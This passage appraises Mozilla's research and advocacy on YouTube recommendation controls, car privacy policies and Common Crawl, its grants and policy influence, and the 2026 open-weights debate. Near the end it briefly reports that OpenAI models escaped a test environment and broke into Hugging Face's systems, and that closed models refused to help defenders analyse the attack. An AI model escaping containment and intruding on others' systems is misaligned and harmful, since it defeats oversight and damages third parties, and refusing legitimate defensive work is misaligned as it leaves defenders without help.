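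Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) gives the rates for each group, though it wrongly describes them as shares of participants. In the control group, 39% of the pairs were bad. The rate was 22% with "Don't recommend channel", 28% with removal from the watch history, and 35% with either "Dislike" or "Not interested". According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the best button prevented 43% of bad recommendations and the worst prevented 11%.

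These rates apply only to "high-risk" pairs, which Mozilla's model had identified as likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a rate of about 2.3% across all pairs in the control group. At that rate, roughly one in 43 videos recommended after a user rejected one would resemble it, even if YouTube received no feedback.

Mozilla maintains that the comparison between groups is still valid, but that is true only if the buttons don't change how many pairs count as high-risk. Suppose YouTube makes 1,000 recommendations to the control group, and the model flags 50 as high-risk, of which 20, or 40%, are bad. If a button removes half of the flagged videos, good and bad alike, 25 remain and 10 are bad. The button has prevented half of the bad recommendations, but it seems useless because the rate among flagged pairs is still 40%. Mozilla's figures for the buttons' effectiveness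 could therefore be too low.

The "Don't recommend channel" button has the clearest intended effect, and it mostly worked. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some participants had gone back to the channel themselves.

The easier button seemed to help as well. People who saw it gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 among those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people clicked far more than everyone else. It became significant when Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. But excluding people based on their behavior during an experiment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, so the doubling is likely but not certain.

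YouTube rejected the study. The Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* quotes YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez, who said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla hadn't considered how YouTube's systems work. The point about topics is partly fair, since a person who rejects one football video may want to see others. Mozilla acknowledged that a single click need not suppress a whole subject, but its participants had pressed a button that said "Stop Recommending".

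#### An independent test

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the same controls with simulated viewers in August 2022. As Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, explain, each bot watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism that is hostile to religion, and then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating one action up to 40 times. The results were very different from Mozilla's:

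| Button | Bad recommendations prevented, compared with a control group (Mozilla) | Fall in unwanted homepage recommendations (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" performed worst in Mozilla's experiment and best in Michigan's, most likely because Michigan's bots used it more persistently. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and otherwise used YouTube as usual. The bots tried to remove a single topic and watched nothing else while doing so. Both results can be right, because the button works well for someone determined to remove one subject but does little for someone who clicks it occasionally.

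The Michigan results are also hard to reconcile with YouTube's account of its controls. "Not interested" removed videos from similar channels that the bots had never rejected, so with enough use it did come close to filtering out a topic. Both studies found that the controls work better on the homepage than beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect. They also surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. This supports Mozilla's case for making the controls easier to find, although its claim that they barely work is too strong.

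Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found similar results on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They made exact copies of simulated accounts to see what would have happened if the same viewer had acted differently. "Not interested" was also the most effective control on TikTok, but users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it. When accounts stopped rejecting a topic and began watching it again, it often took over their feeds. Many of Mozilla's volunteers said that unwanted videos eventually came back, and some may have caused this themselves by watching similar ones.

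### Recommendations and extreme videos

Mozilla opened *YouTube Regrets* with the story of Sam, a depressed 13-year-old who joined the far right partly because of recommended videos. It wrote that YouTube's algorithm steers people towards extreme content and then offers them "more and more extreme ideas". Mozilla could not test this with its own data, because the extension recorded at most five pages from the previous five hours, and a change in someone's politics would take much longer. In 43.3% of the cases with such a record, the regretted recommendation was unrelated to what the volunteer had been watching, so it was not a step towards a more extreme version of the same content. One person was listening to Art Garfunkel when YouTube suggested a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate.

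Later research offers only limited support for the idea of a path. After the Michigan bots had watched 40 videos from the alt-right, a white nationalist movement, such videos rose from 2% to 20% of their homepage recommendations. But about three quarters of these came from channels the bots had already watched. For left-wing politics, more than nine in ten recommended videos came from new channels. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether YouTube was limiting recommendations from unfamiliar alt-right channels or whether few such channels were left on the site.

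Studies of real viewers have reached similar conclusions. In 2023 Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that Americans who watched extremist channels typically subscribed to them already or followed links from other websites. In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built bots that copied real people's viewing histories and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. But Muhammad Haroon and colleagues found in 2023 that, for bots with very right-wing histories, the share of problematic channels grew as the bots followed a chain of recommendations.

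More recent work looks at the channels as well as the software. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) combined a year of American viewers' YouTube histories with surveys at the start and end of that year. It compared 52 people who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action with 286 whose views had hardly changed. The videos watched by the first group contained 13% more language of grievance and 6.8% more anger. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched, but among those who became more extreme, changes in the anger of the videos they watched also came before changes in the anger of the videos channels produced. With 52 people and no random assignment, the study can't establish that the videos changed anyone's mind.

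Recommendations thus seem to give committed viewers more of what they already watch, and sometimes show other viewers videos they did not expect, but researchers have not shown that they turn many ordinary viewers into extremists. Most of this evidence describes YouTube between 2020 and 2023 and may be out of date. Bots also behave less naturally than people, and according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), the findings of bot-based audits are hard to reproduce and short-lived.

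### Cars and their privacy policies

Mozilla studied products such as cars by reading documents rather than asking volunteers to report what they saw, as it had with YouTube, because drivers can't see what a car sends to its manufacturer. Its buyer's guide, \*Privacy Not Included, has rated internet-connected products since 2017 as part of the effort to make consumers more demanding. For a review published in September 2023, Jen Caltrider, Misha Rykov and Zoë MacDonald spent more than 600 hours on the privacy policies, apps and security records of 25 car brands.

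All 25 car brands failed the review, which had not happened with any other type of product. According to the review, 21 brands (84%) said they could share personal data with other businesses, and 19 (76%) said they could sell it. Fourteen (56%) said they could give data to governments or the police on request, even without a court order. Only Renault and Dacia, which belong to the same European group, told all drivers that they could have their data deleted. Mozilla couldn't confirm that any of the brands met its minimum security standards.

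Some of the 25 brands share an owner. General Motors alone owns four, so its lawyers can move each percentage by 16 points. The more basic limit is that a privacy policy establishes only what a company reserves the right to do, and lawyers often write policies broadly to protect the company. Nissan's policy made headlines for listing "sexual activity" among the data it might collect, but the company said it did not knowingly collect such information.

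Still, broad permissions matter, because drivers have little protection if a company decides to use them. The policies could not show what companies actually did with the data, but in March 2024 *The New York Times* reported that General Motors had been sharing details of people's driving with data brokers, which sold them to insurers. Some drivers learned of this only when their premiums went up.

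### Common Crawl

Mozilla also studied the text that language models learn from. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Mozilla researcher Stefan Baack examined Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has collected billions of web pages since 2008 and makes them freely available. He interviewed its staff, read its public records, and checked what developers had published about 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 (64%) were trained on some version of the archive.

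Documents are better evidence of what training data developers used than of what carmakers do, because the developers were describing work they had already done. Mozilla wrote that more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) behind GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. OpenAI's paper on the model confirms that the archive supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected. But OpenAI used its smaller, better sources more often during training, so Common Crawl made up only 60% of the tokens used in training.

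Baack's main concern was how Common Crawl's data is filtered before models are trained on it. Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive because some researchers want to study it, and expects others to filter the data for their own needs. Many developers instead relied on ready-made versions with crude filters. The makers of one popular version, C4, deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities. This removed pornography, but also harmless pages by and about gay people, while racist text that avoided the listed words could remain.

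Baack showed that these filters were widely used, but could not show how much they changed the models. To measure the effect, someone would have to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare their answers, as Mozilla had compared its buttons with a placebo.

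## Grants, campaigns and influence on AI policy

Besides doing research, Mozilla tried to change AI by paying people to build, teach and investigate, running public campaigns, and lobbying governments. Surman and colleagues listed this work in the 2024 update to the trustworthy AI paper, along with changes in law and business that they credited partly to Mozilla.

### Grants and investments

Surman and colleagues gave amounts for four programmes:

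| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Computing Challenge | $2.7 million to 33 institutions | University courses on the social effects of computing |
| Mozilla Technology Fund, Data Futures Lab and related grants | $1.3 million committed in 2023 | Technical projects, including new ways of governing data |
| Mozilla.ai | $30 million in 2023 | A company that makes tools for open source AI |
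| Mozilla Ventures | $4 million by early 2024 | Investments in start-ups that work on trustworthy AI |

The Foundation has also supported more than 50 fellows since 2019. Among them, Deborah Raji worked on tools for auditing algorithms, and Abeba Birhane found that hateful content grows as training datasets get larger. *TIME* magazine put both on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. That reflects well on Mozilla's choice of fellows, but it doesn't show how much the fellowships contributed to their influence. In 2020, before Birhane became a fellow, her audit with Vinay Prabhu had already led MIT to withdraw a widely used collection of 80 million images.

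The university grants averaged about $82,000 per institution. Mozilla reported that thousands of students had taken part in the courses, but this figure does not measure whether graduates build software differently. One of the technical grants went to Countering Tenant Screening, a project that exposes bias in the AI services landlords use to assess applicants.

Mozilla put $34 million into companies, compared with $4 million for courses and technical projects. The comparison is rough because investments can earn money back and the figures exclude the cost of the fellows. Some of Mozilla's spending on companies had short-lived results. In May 2023 it bought Fakespot, which used AI to spot fake product reviews. Surman and colleagues presented the service as a way to give consumers more power, but Mozilla closed it in 2025.

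### Testing the claims of influence

Surman and colleagues wrote that Mozilla's campaigns had mobilised more than 500,000 people since 2021, "driving meaningful changes to products and industry standards". Mozilla changes an outcome only when a lawmaker or company acts differently because of its work, rather than just listening to it or citing it. That kind of influence is the hardest to show, because other groups were usually asking for the same thing.

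#### YouTube and access to data

In July 2019, Mozilla gave a fellowship to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who was investigating YouTube's recommendations. According to *Congratulations, YouTube... Now Show Your Work* (Geurkink and McDonald, 2020), Mozilla met YouTube's staff that autumn and then published three requests for more open data about recommendations. By December, however, Mozilla was publishing a list of YouTube's dismissive responses.

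In September 2023 YouTube announced that it would give civil society researchers access to data. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to let researchers, including those at non-profits, study publicly accessible data on their sites, and this duty had applied to YouTube since late August. Surman and colleagues described the announcement as "following a multi-year campaign by Mozilla", but the law explains the timing better. The campaign may have influenced what YouTube offered, but the claim of a link comes from Mozilla itself.

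Since October 2025, the law has gone further by letting researchers approved by national regulators request platforms' internal data to study serious risks to society. This could eventually help answer questions that Mozilla's volunteers couldn't, such as what YouTube recommends to people who would never install a browser extension.

#### The EU AI Act

Surman and colleagues' boldest claim was that Mozilla had "played a key role" in the EU's AI Act and, with its allies, had successfully pushed for more transparency, binding rules for foundation models (large models that others adapt for many purposes), and duties for companies along the supply chain.

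The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for foundation models, but the final AI Act does. Mozilla plausibly helped bring about this change. But ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and many of them wanted such rules for their own reasons. Mozilla's claim to a key role is its own assessment, and Surman and colleagues did not name any amendment it wrote or vote it changed.

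The rules for these models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI, have applied since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act exempts open source developers from some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risks. This exemption fits Mozilla's request that regulation protect openness. *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O’Brien, 2026) lists a Commission announcement that it would start enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025, it had proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, including the hiring and lending software that Mozilla made a priority in 2019.

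#### Evidence to legislators

In 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of private forums on AI. Mozilla says lawmakers sought advice from it and its fellows, and Raji wrote in *The Atlantic* about attending one of the forums. Mozilla's written statement urged senators not to treat AI as simply open or closed, and asked for strong privacy laws such as the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Congress never passed.

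Surman and colleagues also report that Mozilla.ai gave evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. Mozilla.ai said that small companies struggled to get computing power and that the government should invest in AI infrastructure. In February 2024 the committee recommended making competition an explicit aim of AI policy, which was close to Mozilla.ai's position. However, the committee heard many witnesses, and the British government doesn't have to follow its advice.

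#### Carmakers

According to Surman and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey cited Mozilla's review of car privacy when he wrote to 14 car companies to demand information about how they collected, used and sold personal data. A letter from one senator can't compel an answer, but it brought Mozilla's findings directly to the companies' attention.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against General Motors for selling data about drivers' locations and behaviour. This was the clearest penalty, and it came after *The New York Times*, not Mozilla, had exposed the sales.

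Surman and colleagues also credited pressure from the review with leading the carmakers' trade association to call for a federal privacy law in September 2023. The timing is consistent with that claim, but carmakers had their own reason to want a federal law, because it could replace differing state rules.

#### The 2024 review of open-weight models

Mozilla's part in the US government's review of open-weight models is better documented. President Biden ordered the review in 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted a joint letter for the consultation. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024),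 went to the Commerce Secretary on behalf of civil society groups and academics. Mozilla also submitted its own comments.

NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them. Mozilla wanted this outcome, and its *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) expressed appreciation that the agency had "heard these concerns". Mozilla particularly welcomed the idea that openness is a spectrum and the concept of marginal risk, which is the danger that an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.

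Mozilla was far from alone in proposing them. NTIA received 332 comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The report's endnotes quote seven other organisations that described openness as a spectrum or gradient, including Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Mozilla helped organise one side of the consultation, but NTIA could easily have reached the same conclusion without it.

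The advice was also conditional. In an appendix, NTIA sketched how officials might decide whether a model made it too easy to build a weapon. If using the model required a specialised doctorate and the law tightly controlled the materials, the government might do nothing. If an average adult could use it with materials from a local shop, restricting the weights would be one option. NTIA also treated the risk of AI escaping human control as "as-yet speculative", partly because the agents of 2024 couldn't carry out complex tasks independently. Agents now can, so the review supports openness less strongly than it did then.

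### Google's money and Mozilla's investments

Critics have long pointed out that Mozilla campaigns against the power of large technology companies while depending on one of them. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox and is Mozilla's biggest source of revenue, according to RTTNews' *Mozilla Aims to Bring Openness and User Control to the AI Era*. In May 2025 the Corporation's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of its revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. These figures imply that Google supplied roughly three quarters of the total. The analyst Rob Enderle described this as "living on Google's generosity" in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla’s open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024).

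Surman answers that both companies have an interest in keeping the web open. Mozilla's years of public attacks on YouTube, which Google owns, are a better defence. But Mozilla's dependence on Google still matters. Muhlheim testified after a court had found that Google illegally monopolised search, and the US government wanted to ban payments like those Mozilla receives. Mozilla opposed the ban, arguing that it would hurt independent browsers. That may well be right, but Mozilla had a strong reason to say so either way. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue but banned exclusive deals.

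Mozilla also has a financial interest in the open source AI it recommends. Besides its earlier investments, it plans to commit more than $1.4 billion of its reserves to making AI more open and trustworthy, according to eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy*. Its leaders present the plan as a continuation of Mozilla's fight against Microsoft and a way to counter the concentration of power in AI.

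This explains why Mozilla is investing, but the conflict remains because restrictions on open models could damage projects it has paid for. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), applies a similar test to others. He observes that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, and calls this "just where the incentives point". The Foundation has no shareholders, so its incentive is probably weaker than a chipmaker's or an AI company's, but its claims about open models warrant the same scrutiny as a company's.

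### The 2024 layoffs

On 30 October 2024 the Foundation's executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff by email that it was closing its advocacy and global programs divisions. The Foundation cut 30% of its staff, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024). Mozilla did not say how many people lost their jobs, but SiliconANGLE cited a report that the Foundation had about 120 employees, which would mean about 36 layoffs.

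Mozilla's spokesman, Brandon Borrman, denied that the Foundation had dropped advocacy. He called it "still a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and said Mozilla was revisiting its approach (Darmody, 2024, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*). The claim has some support, since an organisation can campaign without a separate division, and in August 2026 Mozilla still listed advocacy among the Foundation's activities, alongside education, funding and innovation. But a long campaign like the one against YouTube needs people who return to the same company year after year. In 2026 some of Mozilla's most visible advocacy has come from its executives, through essays and joint letters.

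### What Mozilla funds and promotes now

Mozilla's plans for 2025 relied more on building and teaching. In *Shaping AI we can trust*, Bdeir announced grants for arts organisations in underserved communities to learn about AI and try new programs. The computing courses would expand into "Responsible AI", starting with schools in South Africa. Mozilla was also working with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, on a large dataset of openly licensed text.

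Bdeir also described early policy work on "public AI", an alternative to commercial AI that open source communities, non-profits and government laboratories would build together. Governments can afford computers that volunteers can't, which partly solves the problem of cost, but the projects would then depend on political support.

In November 2025 Mozilla launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI training data. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that its founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, wants "fair value exchange" between those who create data and those who use it. The idea grew out of Common Voice, Mozilla's collections of speech in hundreds of languages, to which more than half a million people have contributed. As generative AI spread, some contributing communities began to ask who profited from the data they had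 given away.

The Data Collective lets communities set the terms for sharing their data. They can share it freely, require credit, limit its use to research or education, restrict it to certain places, or ask for payment. This is the closest Mozilla has come to the data trusts and cooperatives it had high hopes for in 2020. It also responds to the problem Mozilla found with Common Crawl, that developers train on huge collections of text without asking the people who wrote it.

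The Data Collective also complicates Mozilla's case for openness. The Open Source Initiative's rules for software forbid licences that exclude particular groups or uses, but the Data Collective lets contributors exclude both. A model trained on restricted data could still be open source AI, because the initiative's AI definition doesn't always require developers to release their data. Enforcing contributors' restrictions is a harder problem. Someone could download a speech collection for research and later use it in a commercial product, and the speakers would be unlikely to find out while developers keep their training data secret.

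Mozilla has also taken its case to governments outside the United States. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) called for middle powers to lead on open source AI. He cited Canada's national AI strategy, the EU's plans to favour open source when it buys technology, and a British fund for open source developers. These policies show that governments want alternatives to American and Chinese companies, though Surman did not claim that Mozilla had caused them.

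Making open AI convenient may be the harder task. Mozilla concedes in *Owners, not renters*, its strategy for open source AI, that closed systems are winning because they are "genuinely easier to use". A developer can get a model, computing power, safeguards and billing from a single company. Government support for open models won't help much if developers have to assemble these pieces themselves.

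### The 2026 debate over open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 matched leading American models in several areas. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable (training its own model on Fable's outputs). The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on *The New York Times*, reports that senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. A source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) instead predicted a "slower and more durable" campaign, using government purchasing rules and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

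Mozilla was one of the 25 original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July against premature restrictions. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft led the effort, and the number of signatories had grown to 235 by early August. Mozilla had once set out to break Microsoft's browser monopoly. Krikorian acknowledged that Mozilla did not always agree with the other signatories but said it believed in "the spirit and substance of the letter".

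The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. For example, that month OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own computers, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This shows an advantage of open models in an emergency, but it is a weaker argument for releasing every model to everyone, since AI companies could also give trusted defenders special access to closed ones.

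Krikorian went further in his essay a week later, replying to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Krikorian wrote that a company can only cut off its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". Some of them were customers, however. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that it had banned the accounts involved. Krikorian argued more convincingly that most of the leading open models come from companies beyond the US government's reach. An American ban could keep those models from American businesses while foreign attackers continued to use them.

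Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later Amodei wrote in response that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Axios noted that companies' positions often followed their business models. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, while Anthropic makes its money selling access to closed ones. OpenAI also sells mostly closed models but signed the letter, so business interests don't fully explain the companies' positions.

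The administration backed off for now. The Decoder attributes this to pressure from Silicon Valley, where executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had built a counter-argument through private messages and calls. It does not mention Mozilla. Mozilla helped make the public case and got much of what it wanted, but those companies had far more economic power and better access to the White House.

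In the AI framework it completed in early August, the White House asks companies to voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It says that nothing in the framework should restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the framework did not settle what to do about Chinese models, and officials still had other tools, including trade restrictions. Mozilla made a pause sound like a final decision when it wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models.
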